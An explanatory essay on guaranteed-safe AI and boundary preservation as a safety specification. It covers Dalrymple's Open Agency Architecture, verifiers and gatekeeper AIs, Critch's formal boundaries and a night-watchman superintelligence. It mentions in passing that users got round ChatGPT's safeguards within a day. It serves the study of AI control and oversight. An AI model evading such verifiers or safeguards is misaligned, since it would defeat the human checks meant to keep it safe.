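# Boundary preservation as a formal safety specification in guaranteed-safe AI designs

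## Background: world models, specifications, verifiers and boundaries

Boundary preservation is a proposed safety rule for advanced AI systems. It forbids an AI system from breaking into the bodies of others or, on wider readings, into their homes and institutions. The proposal belongs to a family of designs called guaranteed-safe AI, in which engineers write a mathematical model of the world, state a safety rule in the model's terms, and have a program prove that the AI system will keep to the rule. David Dalrymple ("davidad" online), who launched a research programme on such designs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), suggested in 2022 that the rule should be about boundaries.

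Formal proof is attractive because testing can uncover faults but cannot show that none remain, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a clean test record is reliable only while conditions stay the same. A car that drives a million miles without human intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the trial, and people who get used to such cars may start to drive more aggressively around them. The paper draws a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

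### The three parts, in a warehouse

Take a robot that carries crates through a warehouse where people also work. The owner wants an assurance that it will not run into anyone.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the warehouse changes over time, including in response to the robot's actions. It contains states (where the robot and every worker are, and how fast they are moving), actions (accelerate, brake, turn) and observations (the positions that ceiling cameras report). Given a state and an action, the model returns what may happen next. Suppose the engineers specify that the robot travels at 2 metres per second at most, that it slows by 2 metres per second every second when braking, that braking starts a tenth of a second after the command, and that a worker may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second. The model then allows every path a worker could take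 within that limit instead of predicting one, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way generally, since nobody can write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable.

The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects on the modelled world are acceptable. Here it might be that the robot never touches a person while it is moving. This specification needs the world model because the same command to turn left can be harmless or dangerous, depending on whether someone is standing there.

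A *policy* is a rule that gives the AI's action in each situation. Formally, it is a function from everything the AI has observed and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. This robot follows a crude policy of braking and staying put as long as anyone is within three metres. A *trajectory* is one possible step-by-step history of the modelled world over a finite time, such as one shift in which particular workers take particular paths. A single policy can lead to more trajectories than anyone could simulate.

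The *verifier* is a program that checks a proof or computes a bound showing that the policy meets the specification in the world model. Here, the robot needs one second and one metre to stop from full speed. A worker walking straight at it covers 1.5 metres in that second, and the gap between them shrinks by another 0.35 metres before the brakes engage. The total is 2.85 metres, which is less than three, so the model allows no trajectory in which a moving robot hits a person.

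A calculation like that is not enough for a controller that contains a neural network and operates in a building with hundreds of moving things. The usual approach is to find a *certificate*, a mathematical object that proves a bound or property and is hard to find but easy to check. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the second version of the ARIA programme's thesis, treats this difference in difficulty as the main attraction, because AI can do the hard searching while the checker stays small and trusted. For the robot, a certificate could be a safety margin, defined as the distance to the nearest worker minus the distance the two could still close before the robot stops. The checker confirms that the margin is positive when braking begins and that braking never lets it drop below zero, whatever the worker does. Those facts hold at any moment, so they cover the whole shift. Nobody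 has to trust the program that produced the margin, because a bad certificate fails the check.

Brakes also fail occasionally. Suppose the engineers know only that the probability of failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per stop. They can give the model a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions used when the right one is unknown, and have the verifier take the worst case over it. If the robot makes at most 100 stops in a shift, and the engineers count every failure as a collision, the verifier can show that the probability of a collision is at most one in ten thousand per shift. The credal set lets the engineers separate uncertainty about whether the brakes will fail from uncertainty about the probability of failure.

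Whether a one-in-ten-thousand risk is acceptable is a social decision. In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed-safe system, the specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation. Formally, a specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permitted range. The number need not count every accident in the building, since some, such as those involving human-driven forklifts, would happen without the AI. Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of harm relative to what the world model predicts if the AI does nothing.

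### What a proof "relative to the world model" establishes

The result is a theorem about the modelled warehouse. It protects people in the real warehouse only if that warehouse behaves in a way the model allows. If a worker runs at 4 metres per second, she covers four metres in the second the robot needs to stop, and the theorem no longer applies. Nor does it apply when there is oil on the floor or dirt on a camera lens, unless the engineers included these in the model. The proof also doesn't cover harms that the specification leaves out. For example, a robot that halts correctly beside a worker and then drops a crate on his foot still satisfies the specification.

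Dalrymple et al. give a simple way to include uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, and the proof covers n steps, then the policy should meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A robot that chooses an action ten times a second takes 288,000 steps in an eight-hour shift. If ε is one in a million, the lower bound is about 75%. If ε is one in a billion, it is 99.97%. The true probability may be higher, since an error in the model need not lead to a collision. The theorem is the same in both cases, so the difference between the guarantees comes from the estimate of ε, which the verifier does not supply.

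One partial remedy is to check the model's assumptions during operation. If a camera measures a worker moving at 3 metres per second, the assumptions have failed, and a backup controller should take over. For a warehouse robot, the backup can simply stop the robot, but a car on a motorway needs a more sophisticated response. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs open to dispute. This is a good argument for making assumptions explicit, although explicit assumptions can still be false.

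Robotics engineers routinely write specifications against collisions. Specifications become harder to write as a system's reach grows. For example, it is hard to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about which outcomes count as harm. Dalrymple et al. grade specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules for limited safety properties are at level 3, and a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context is at level 7. Nobody has written a level 7 specification. Verifying a very capable, general AI system therefore requires a rule that covers far more than collisions but is short enough for people to write down and inspect.

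### The Open Agency Architecture

Two years earlier, Dalrymple (davidad) had addressed the most ambitious form of this problem. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), he asked how to build an AI system that would help end the "acute risk period", roughly the years in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI, without becoming a catastrophe itself. He presented his answer as an early draft.

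The phrase "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler, then at Oxford. In *The Open Agency Model*, he objects to the picture of advanced AI as a single opaque agent that forms and carries out its own plans. He would have some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, and others perform limited steps under a budget and a schedule, much as an organisation does when it builds a factory.

Dalrymple's version begins with a world model. AI services draft pieces of it from scientific data, and people review the pieces as programmers review one another's code. Other services help stakeholders express what they want in the model's formal language. Some of these look for trajectories that satisfy everything people have asked for so far but that people would hate. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, is then used to search inside the model for policies that do well. A verified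 simulator searches for ways each policy could go wrong, with formal guarantees. A bargaining procedure picks a policy that cannot be improved for one stakeholder without making it worse for another, and people review the choice before the system acts. The system then gives short tasks to narrower policies, which have their own time limits.

The plan rests on four hypotheses:

- *Scientific sufficiency*: developers can train a predictive world model that covers enough of the world to end the acute risk period and that a group of humans fully understands.
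- *Deontic sufficiency*: there is a list of forbidden features, readable by humans, whose avoidance is feasible and makes existential safety very likely.
- *Model-checking feasibility*: a formally verified checker, with AI to speed it up, can establish bounds on a policy's behaviour soon enough for the people who matter to adopt the method.
- *Time-bounded optimisation*: developers can limit a capable system to a fixed period, so that it does not lock in the future for good.

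Dalrymple found all four hypotheses plausible but was "pretty confident" only of the one about time limits. He added that if any of them failed, the failure would show before deployment, so the project would be a flop and not a disaster. This is believable for the world model and the checker, since people would notice a model that predicts badly or a checker that never finishes. It is less clear for deontic sufficiency. If the list of forbidden features lacks something important, the verifier will still return a valid proof, and the gap will be found before deployment only if a person, or one of the services that look for hateful trajectories, happens to notice it.

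In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to the top of the draft saying that his ARIA programme thesis had made it largely outdated. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) keeps the world model, the specification and the proof, but starts with much smaller targets, such as balancing an electricity grid or running a supply chain. Its central component is a "gatekeeper", an AI meant to work out the real-world consequences of another AI system's actions and hold that system to agreed limits. Frontier models search for the proofs, and a formally verified proof-checker checks them. (ARIA has since changed the programme's course again, towards general verification tools.) The thesis calls for specifications under which "some formally defined kind of 'harm'" is very unlikely to occur, but which kind was still as open a question as it had been in 2022.

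### What a boundary is

Dalrymple's candidate answer in 2022 came from work on boundaries. A boundary, in this sense, is the interface through which a system and its surroundings affect each other. The simplest case is a cell membrane. Nutrients and signals pass through its channels and receptors, and a cell whose membrane tears open usually dies. Human skin similarly separates the inside of a body from everything else, with the mouth, eyes and ears as regular routes in. The door of a house lets guests through, while a burglar who climbs in at a back window bypasses it. In each case the separation is causal, meaning that things inside and outside influence each other far less than they would if nothing stood between them, and they do so mostly at the interface.

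Andrew Critch brought the idea of boundaries to AI safety in four posts published between July and December 2022, all listed in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. In July he presented boundaries as a concept missing from utility theory (the mathematics of preference), and in October he defined them formally. His examples include a fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a computer network and a national border.

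Critch warns that by boundaries he does not mean just any constraint or social norm. In the warehouse, the robot's speed limit is a constraint that the manager can raise tomorrow, and keeping to the right in the aisles is a norm that the staff could swap for keeping to the left without harm. A worker's skin exists whether or not anybody has made a rule about it, and a sufficiently detailed physical model of the building would show how it separates the worker's body from its surroundings, even if the word "person" appeared nowhere in the model. The house door is a mixed case. The walls and the lock are physical, but law and custom explain why an unlocked door is not an invitation to strangers. Boundaries depend more on convention as the examples move from skin towards yards and borders, and they become harder to identify from the physics alone.

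A rule about boundaries also covers more than a rule about collisions. A crate that lands on a worker's foot breaks his skin and perhaps a bone, even though the robot never touched him. A specification that describes what must not happen to the worker's body covers this accident as well as a collision, even if nobody foresaw falling crates. Dalrymple gave Critch's work and Scott Garrabrant's related mathematics as the main reason for his optimism about deontic sufficiency. In a January 2023 comment, reproduced in the *«Boundaries/Membranes» AI safety compilation*, he named "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite among possible goals for a powerful AI.

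That goal is still stated in English, but a verifier needs a formula over the states of a world model. A program must be able to evaluate the formula for a system that may act in laboratories, markets and computer networks as well as warehouse aisles. Can "do not break into others" be the property that the verifier checks?

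## The property the verifier would be asked to check

When Dalrymple first proposed boundaries, in 2022, he had no formula to hand to a verifier. He had only the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, one of the four behind his Open Agency Architecture ("deontic" is the logicians' word for matters of duty and permission). In its exact form, davidad's conjecture is that there is a set of features of finite trajectories in the world model, each taking values in (−∞, 0], that meets three conditions:

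- humans can understand the features;
- if all the features are near 0, we can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable;
- it is feasible, with high probability and with scientifically accessible technologies, to bring all the features to 0.

Existential safety means that humanity neither dies out nor suffers an equally permanent catastrophe. A feature is a function that gives each possible history of the modelled world a numerical score. Zero is the best score, and there is no limit to how bad a score can get.

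Chris Lakin, who compiled Dalrymple's remarks on boundaries, repeats an example in *Safety First* (2024). You can know nothing about music and still be confident that your hearing is safe, so long as the sound stays below 80 decibels. As a feature, this is min(0, 80 − L), where L is the loudest level in the history. An evening at 75 decibels scores 0 and an evening at 95 scores −15. A string quartet and a vacuum cleaner can both score 0 because the feature is meant to protect hearing.

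Because the score for each feature cannot rise above 0, a system that has reached 0 on every feature has nothing more to gain. By contrast, an AI system with the goal of maximising human happiness can always do a little better, so it always has a reason to look for stranger ways of raising the number. Dalrymple and colleagues later ruled out unbounded scores in specifications for this reason. They argued that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, since this reduces the pressure to optimise.

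Each feature scores a single history, but the verifier has to judge a policy, which can lead to many histories. Engineers could choose a small tolerance δ and have the verifier compute the lowest probability, across the credal set, that every feature stays above −δ. A result of 0.9999 would mean that the policy has at most a one in ten thousand chance of exceeding the tolerance under any distribution in the set.

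### Readable, sufficient, achievable

The hypothesis requires one list of features to meet all three conditions, and it is easy to meet only two. "Nobody ever dies" is readable and would be sufficient, but no policy could achieve it. "The AI never launches a nuclear missile" is readable and achievable, but it is not sufficient because it leaves out engineered viruses. A complete account of human values might be sufficient, but nobody could read it.

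One objection in the discussion under the 2022 draft was that people judge formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long, so we might as well rely directly on the informal judgement they would use to check them. Dalrymple replied that informal judgement is buggy and inconsistent, both between people and between situations that should be judged the same way. He also hoped that the best definitions would be very short. As evidence that people can check large formal texts, he pointed to Google's several billion lines of code, each of which he said at least three people had reviewed. This is encouraging about how much text people can check, but less so about whether they would notice a gap in a definition of harm, because such a gap would not crash a program the way a bad line of code often does.

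Sufficiency requires only that features near 0 imply safety, so a safe history may still score badly on some of them. The trajectories are also finite, so the features cover only a limited period, and it is unclear how long that period should be. In the 2022 draft, Dalrymple suggested that the coalition behind the system might set a limit of some decades. In an April 2023 account of his plan, which Lakin quotes in *Safety First*, Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin describe him as optimistic about features that keep people safe for a few weeks until somebody finds a better solution. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. The hypothesis is much easier to believe for weeks than for decades, since a list of forbidden features is less likely to face a situation that nobody imagined. A commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubted sufficiency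 altogether, arguing that no finite set of rules would ensure existential safety and that an AI that followed only a rule such as "don't interfere with others' boundaries" could bring about a dystopia.

The list has to stay modest because the specification must be achievable. Each time the engineers tighten a feature, it becomes more plausible that the specification is sufficient for safety, but the AI has less room to act. If they tighten the features too far, no policy passes and the system is useless.

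### The room between two principles

How much has to be on the list? Dalrymple placed his target property, which he called Q, in a chain:

All Principles That Human CEV Would Endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't Kill Everyone

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a superintelligent AI should ultimately aim at, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish they were. Nobody knows what CEV contains. An arrow means that every history with the property on its left also has the property on its right.

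The chain allows many choices of Q. Suppose a toy world model has 1,000 possible histories. In 10 of them the world satisfies every principle that CEV would endorse, and in 900 of them, including those 10, somebody survives. Q can then be any set of histories that contains the 10 and lies inside the 900, which gives 2⁸⁹⁰ possible sets. Most have no description shorter than a list of their members, so requiring Q to be readable rules out most of them.

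At one end of the range, "Don't kill everyone", taken literally, allows a history in which one person is left alive. Dalrymple wrote of a "vast moral gulf" between the two ends and thought it quite plausible that some natural property lay strictly inside it. He wanted a Q that limits some of the most important bad things and guarantees a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everybody to keep at least their previous standard of living. He said explicitly that he was not aiming for CEV. His precedent was law, which has reduced bad things overall by drawing increasingly formal lines around what is definitely bad. He accepted that humanity would need something more ambitious in the long run, and called the plan a compromise forced by short timelines.

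If the right-hand arrow fails, some history in which everyone dies passes the check, and if the left-hand arrow fails, Q rules out histories that are entirely good. The second problem arises quickly for boundaries. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Dalrymple gives the example of a patient who wants a surgeon to cut out a tumour. An AI that prevents every blade from entering every body would stop the operation, yet a good world has surgeons in it. He hoped that Andrew Critch's idea of a boundary protocol, a rule by which someone can permit a crossing, would solve this, but he did not see how to work out the mathematics.

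The deontic sufficiency hypothesis does not strictly need the left-hand arrow. A property that forbids some good things can still be sufficient for safety, and Dalrymple and colleagues call specifications that are sufficient but not necessary "conservative." Their example is an AI with no incentive to influence the outside world at all. Such a rule would rule out whatever good the AI would have done, and a property that kept people from having surgery would not last long anyway, because the people living under it would insist on changing it.

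A commenter under Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) argued that no boundary property could be both necessary and sufficient for safety. If the definition is narrow, there are easily described ways to torture or destroy someone without violating their boundary. If it is broad enough to cover a person's entire state, people violate one another's boundaries constantly. This objection would defeat the proposal if it held for every possible definition. Another reader correctly replied that the commenter had given no argument for the general case, but a single definition that avoids both problems would be a better answer.

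### Why Dalrymple expected boundaries to fill it

The argument for the right-hand arrow is that an AI that set out to kill everyone would have to do something to everyone's body, and bullets, poisons and engineered viruses all get in from outside. Dalrymple therefore thought the property needed little ethics. *Safety First* quotes him as saying that it would not keep people from dying of cancer, which "takes place inside", but would work against violence and pandemics. He never claimed it was all of Q. In the dialogue with Lakin, he agreed that clean water, clean air and a small number of other needs would require separate specifications. He had earlier said that Q would presumably be a conjunction of many properties, with boundaries as the most important.

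Lakin's *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), where "MVP" stands for "minimum viable product", lists two more of Dalrymple's reasons for using boundaries. Boundaries seem to explain why many acts are wrong when that is otherwise hard to explain, and it seems possible to define them by an algorithm. A third reason is that a world model built with the help of AI systems may divide the world up in ways no human would, and may change those divisions as it learns, so a word like "dignity" may correspond to nothing in it. Dalrymple hoped that a boundary, as a causal pattern, could still be found in such a model, and that a rule about it would guarantee at least that people stay alive.

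In a January 2023 comment, he judged the defence of boundaries far less ambitious and idiosyncratic than "human values", and far less unnatural than corrigibility, a disposition to let people correct the AI or switch it off. By 2024 he was stating the goal in moral terms. He wanted to formalise rules against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation, a division he borrowed from the philosopher Garrett Cullity.

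*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the joint paper of May 2024 by Dalrymple and colleagues, never names boundaries as a candidate specification. Its scale of specifications places hand-written rules for limited properties at level 3 and a complete encoding of human wishes at level 7. At level 4, engineers write the rule in logic but leave neural networks to recognise the human concepts in it. At level 5, AI systems draft the parts and humans audit all of them. At level 6, people write comprehensive safety properties by hand, with great effort. A boundary property that covered every person and every means of harm would belong at level 6, or at level 5 if AI systems had drafted it.

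The paper's worked examples are mostly narrower, such as translating C code into Rust without changing what it does or adding vulnerabilities, and screening DNA orders for sequences that could help to make pathogens. One of its suggested quick wins, a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials, is effectively a boundary property, though the paper doesn't call it one. The paper may have left the choice of specification open on purpose, since it has seventeen authors and several research programmes to represent. Its warning about proxies for harm also applies to boundaries. A proxy that matches people's judgements well in ordinary conditions can stop matching them once a capable system optimises against it, so the definition has to be very accurate.

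### One house, five people

"Do not break into others" applies only to the AI's own conduct. The goal Dalrymple named in 2023, "Defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", also covers what other people do. The two require different things of the AI when someone else is the aggressor.

Suppose a man has trapped five people in a walled courtyard and is attacking them. The only quick way in is through the house next door, whose owner is away and has nothing to do with the attack. An AI controls a security robot that could break down her door and stop him. The break-in scores −1 for the owner, and the attack, if it isn't stopped, scores −10 for each of the five people.

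| | The AI stays out | The AI breaks in |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the house | 0 | −1 |
| Each of the five | −10 | 0 |
| Violations by the AI itself | 0 | −1 |
| Total over everyone | −50 | −1 |
| Worst-off person | −10 | −1 |

If the property covers only the AI's own boundary violations, the AI can satisfy it fully by staying out and leaving the five to the attacker. If the property requires the AI to minimise violations by anyone, the AI breaks down the door to protect them.

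Philosophers know this choice from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick described a "utilitarianism of rights", on which the goal is to minimise total rights violations in the world. He objected that it would justify punishing an innocent man to calm a mob that would otherwise commit worse crimes. He held instead that rights are side constraints, which limit what you may do in pursuit of any goal, including preventing violations by others. His reason was that there are only separate people, with no social whole that gains when one of them suffers for the benefit of others, and the innocent man would get nothing in return for his punishment. Nozick hoped largely to avoid the question of whether a side constraint gives way when the alternative is a "catastrophic moral horror", but the question is hard to avoid for a system whose purpose is to prevent catastrophe.

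Dalrymple's best-known version counts violations by anyone. In tweets from August 2022, reproduced in Lakin's *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, he described a "night watchman" that would take over once the acute risk period has passed. It would be a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a single agency with the final say in the world, and it would give its citizens, who might include AIs, a baseline of security and nothing more. Everyone could then have their own AI, because the watchman would stop these AIs from going to war.

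He gave the watchman a utility function. For each citizen i, let bᵢ be the extent to which anyone has violated their boundaries and rᵢ the extent to which they fall short of baseline access to natural resources, both of them 0 at best and otherwise negative. The watchman's utility is the minimum over all citizens, which we can write as

U = minᵢ min(bᵢ, rᵢ).

The name comes from the night-watchman state, the minimal government Nozick defended, which protects its citizens from violence and theft. The structure is closer to the view he rejected, a utilitarianism of rights, since breaking down the door raises U. It differs from that view because a minimum ignores the number of violations. If the attacker were only going to damage the homes of the five, at −1 each, U would be −1 whether or not the AI broke in, so the watchman would be indifferent between one violation and five. The minimum does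 protect individuals, because no number of small benefits to other citizens can make up for one grave violation.

Now suppose that on the same day, someone on another continent suffers a violation of −50 that the watchman cannot prevent. U is then −50 whether the robot goes in or stays out, so the watchman has no reason to help the five. The function gives useful guidance only where the worst violations are preventable, which means in a world already nearly free of them. Dalrymple did intend the watchman for a later, safer period, though, and a designer could repair the formula by comparing the second-worst outcomes whenever the worst are equal.

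In February 2023 Dalrymple wrote that a watchman able to make credible threats of force was necessary, though perhaps it should only defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors". Because aggressors are citizens too, his formula does not allow the watchman to kill an aggressor to prevent injuries that are less bad than death.

Eric Neyman, who came to the idea independently, worked out many of the practical details of such a watchman in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) His watchman would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences, and would leave single murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would announce that the invasion could not succeed and, if that didn't work, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. To do all this,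 it would have to watch the world closely enough to notice a bioterrorist and be stronger than every state. One commenter found this alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. Another asked what counts as starting violence, and whether it would include squatting, or Beijing sending police officers to Taiwan to make arrests. Neyman proposes a panel or a bargaining procedure for such cases. That is reasonable for a treaty but of little use to a verifier, because the formula it checks must already contain the answer.

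Errors are more dangerous under this version too. An AI that only has to avoid committing violations itself needs to predict the effects of its own actions, but a watchman also has to predict the effects of everyone else's. If it watched over eight billion people and wrongly foresaw an attack once in every million person-days, it would raise 8,000 false alarms a day, each of which might lead to a forced entry. Dalrymple accepted the drawback that a single failure of a watchman's robustness could lose everything.

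The narrower rule is not sufficient for existential safety, because an AI that never violates a boundary can coexist with another AI, built by somebody else, that kills everyone. Features that score only the first AI's conduct would all be at 0 while this happened, and an AI that did nothing would have a perfect score. The narrower rule can therefore support existential safety only in combination with a task that deals with other people's AIs. Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin describe Dalrymple's plan as such a combination, in which most of the requirements are prohibitions, many of them on violating boundaries, and a few represent the process that is supposed to end the acute risk period.

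In *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, Lakin describes an AI with the task of minimising boundary violations for its citizens, says he disagrees with this implementation, and promises an alternative in another post. His later *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024) begins with how violations happen. For a sword to stab a cat, there has to be a sword, the sword and the cat have to meet, and the cat has to be too weak to resist. Each condition suggests a different defence, and only one of them involves acting against whoever holds the sword. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* likewise urged people to use technology to make boundaries stronger and better at defending themselves.

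In the courtyard, this would have meant fitting a better lock on the gate last year. Even the narrower rule permits an AI to strengthen people's defences, since fitting locks with the owners' consent violates nobody's boundary. Strengthening defences does not replace that rule or the watchman's, because the gate is open on the day of the attack and the verifier still has to approve or reject a policy for the robot.

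### Measuring against doing nothing

Dalrymple's 2022 draft contains both versions, one after the other. In a footnote to the word "feasible", Dalrymple adds an initial fixed period after deployment, in which the AI is building planetary-scale infrastructure. During that period, the scoring would cover only the counterfactual impact of the AI's own actions on the features. Afterwards, presumably, the features would count violations by anyone. The delay makes the specification achievable, because people attack one another every day and no AI could bring a worldwide count of violations to 0 immediately after deployment.

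Counterfactual impact requires a comparison, and the natural one is the do-nothing baseline, meaning what the world model predicts if the AI does not act. If fᵢ is the score for person i, the AI's contribution could be

cᵢ = min(0, fᵢ(with the AI's actions) − fᵢ(if it does nothing)).

If the AI does nothing in the courtyard, the five score −10 each and the owner scores 0. Breaking in gives the owner a difference of −1. Each of the five gains 10, but the formula cuts gains off at 0, so the rescue earns no credit and the break-in still counts against the AI. Staying out scores 0 throughout. Without the cut-off, a designer who added up the differences would get +49 for breaking in, and what was meant as a limit on the AI's own conduct would become a utilitarianism of rights again. It is unclear from the footnote which sum Dalrymple had in mind. He did address omissions in a reply under *Agent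 membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. Asked about someone who has a cure and withholds it from a dying person, he answered that this was definitely not a boundary violation, because failing to do good is not a counterfactual impact. Another reader asked whether he was sure of this even when the disease was about to break through the boundary and the cure would prevent it.

Under this baseline, the AI is also responsible for harms it causes indirectly. If it gives the man in the courtyard a weapon, or publishes a recipe for a virus that somebody else makes, the resulting injuries count against it because they would not have happened otherwise. But comparing individual histories attributes far too many harms to the AI. A delivery robot that delays a car by two seconds changes which cars meet at every later junction, and after a few weeks different people will die on the road, including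 some who would have lived if the robot had stayed in its depot. A designer can avoid this by comparing each person's probability of harm with and without the AI. The virus recipe would still count because it raises everyone's risk, but the robot's delay would not because it barely changes anyone's.

The choice of baseline also matters. Doing nothing is easy to define for a robot standing in its depot, but for an AI that already runs a country's electricity grid, it could mean that human operators take over or that the country loses power. If the baseline is a national blackout, almost anything the AI does would look harmless.

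## Writing a boundary into a world model

Both versions of the rule give each person a score, and a verifier can compute that score only if the world model specifies which of its variables make up the person. A bare model doesn't include this information. The warehouse model, for example, is a long list of quantities that change over time, and nothing in the list marks a worker's heart rate as part of the worker or the battery's charge as part of the robot. For this step, Dalrymple relies on Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), which divides such a list into an inside, an outside and an interface between them.

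Critch begins with a Markov chain, a process in which the future depends on the past only through the present. Wₜ is a complete description of the world at time t, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible state at time t + 1. Engineers' world models leave out nearly everything, so applying the definition to one goes beyond the post, where Critch left compressed descriptions for later.

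### Sorting the variables

Suppose a model of one worker and her surroundings has nine variables. The engineers sort them into four parts.

| Part | Variables | What their next values may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Interior, V | her heart rate, the bones of her foot, where she means to go | V, A, P |
| Active boundary, A | the movement of her legs, the sound from her mouth | V, A, P |
| Passive boundary, P | the light reaching her eyes, the sound reaching her ears | A, P, E |
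| Environment, E | the position of the robot, the position of a crate | A, P, E |

Every state variable belongs to exactly one of the four parts. The parts need not be connected regions of space.

The last column contains the actual boundary. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) gives an easy way into it: imagine a person who influences only herself over time, then an environment that influences only itself, and then ask what lies between them. With a prime for the value at the next step, the combined rule is

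Pr(V′, A′, P′, E′ | V, A, P, E) = r(V′, A′ | V, A, P) · s(P′, E′ | A, P, E).

Critch calls r the decision rule and s the situation rule. E does not appear in r, so nothing outside the worker can change her heart, bones, plans or legs in a single step except through the interface. V does not appear in s, so her thoughts affect the world only through what she does or says. If the robot turns into her aisle, the light at her eyes changes one step later, her plan changes at the second step, her legs move at the third, and by the fourth she is standing in the robot's way. A reflex takes one step fewer, because P can act on A directly.

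Statisticians call an interface like this a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside independent of the outside. Critch's boundary is an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because it has separate channels for inward and outward influence, and approximate because real skin leaks. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his co-authors draw almost the same division, but they also assume that an organism minimises surprise, which Critch considers a mistake.

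Scott Garrabrant objected to the split between A and P in the comments under Critch's post. Both sides, or neither, may control some parts of an interface, such as the worker's hand on a trolley that somebody else is pushing. Garrabrant would let the two parts overlap, while Critch would assign each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Critch's answer suits a verifier better because, if the hand were in both parts, r and s would each give a probability for its next position, and the two probabilities could differ.

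### Influence that bypasses the interface

When a crate lands on the worker's foot, something in E changes something in V without passing through her eyes or ears, and the rule above fails for that step. Critch measures such failures with conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. The two measures are

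Infil(φ) = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

where φ is a probability distribution over histories of the world and Agg combines the steps into one number. Infiltration is what the environment now tells you about the worker's interior and actions next, beyond what her interior and interface now already told you. Exfiltration is the mirror image.

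A simple example represents the interior as one bit, which is 1 if a bone in the worker's foot is broken, and the environment as another, which is 1 if the crate above her falls. The crate falls with probability one half, and V, A and P give no information about whether it will. At the next step, the interior bit matches the crate's bit 90% of the time, and a bone sometimes breaks even when the crate doesn't fall. For someone who doesn't know whether the crate fell, the odds of a broken bone are even, which is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing whether it fell reduces the uncertainty to H(0.1) = 0.47 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Infiltration for that step is therefore 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits. It would be zero if the bits matched only half the time, because the crate would then make no difference to the foot, and one bit if they always matched.

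If a warning lamp replaces the crate and the worker's plan replaces the bone, with the plan again following the environmental bit 90% of the time, the correlation is as strong as before but infiltration is zero. The lamp can affect her plan only through the light that reaches her eyes, so once that light is known, the lamp gives no further information about her plan.

The 0.53 can also be derived from decision rules, which must predict the worker's next state without looking at E. The best such rule for the crate gives even odds of a broken bone, and its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities (a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another) is exactly 0.53 bits. No decision rule can describe a system perfectly unless infiltration is zero. Critch uses this idea to complete his definition of a living system. A tight interface is not enough, since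 a thermos flask has one. The system's boundary and interior must also carry out a decision process, and the decisions must keep that process going.

The engineers still have to choose Agg, for which Critch suggests an average, a discounted average or a maximum. If one step in an eight-hour shift at ten steps a second is at 0.53 bits and the other 287,999 are at zero, the average is about two millionths of a bit, but the maximum is still 0.53. A safety specification should take the maximum, because hours of safe operation do not make up for a crushed foot.

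φ comes from the policy and the world model together. If the model has a credal set, there are many possible φ, and the verifier would look for the one with the most infiltration. The choice matters because the measure counts only what somebody could learn. If the crate falls 99% of the time, its fall is hardly news, and the same mechanism yields 0.025 bits, so low infiltration is not the same as no harm.

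For exfiltration, suppose outsiders think the worker is equally likely to be tired or not, and a hidden scanner detects which with 90% accuracy. The flow is again 0.53 bits, this time outward. If she instead tells her manager that she is tired, the information leaves through her mouth, which is part of A, so exfiltration is zero.

### Keeping up with a body that moves

The variables so far have had convenient names such as "the light reaching her eyes", but physics has no such variable. A physical model of the warehouse would have a variable for each small block of space at each moment, and the worker would move from block to block.

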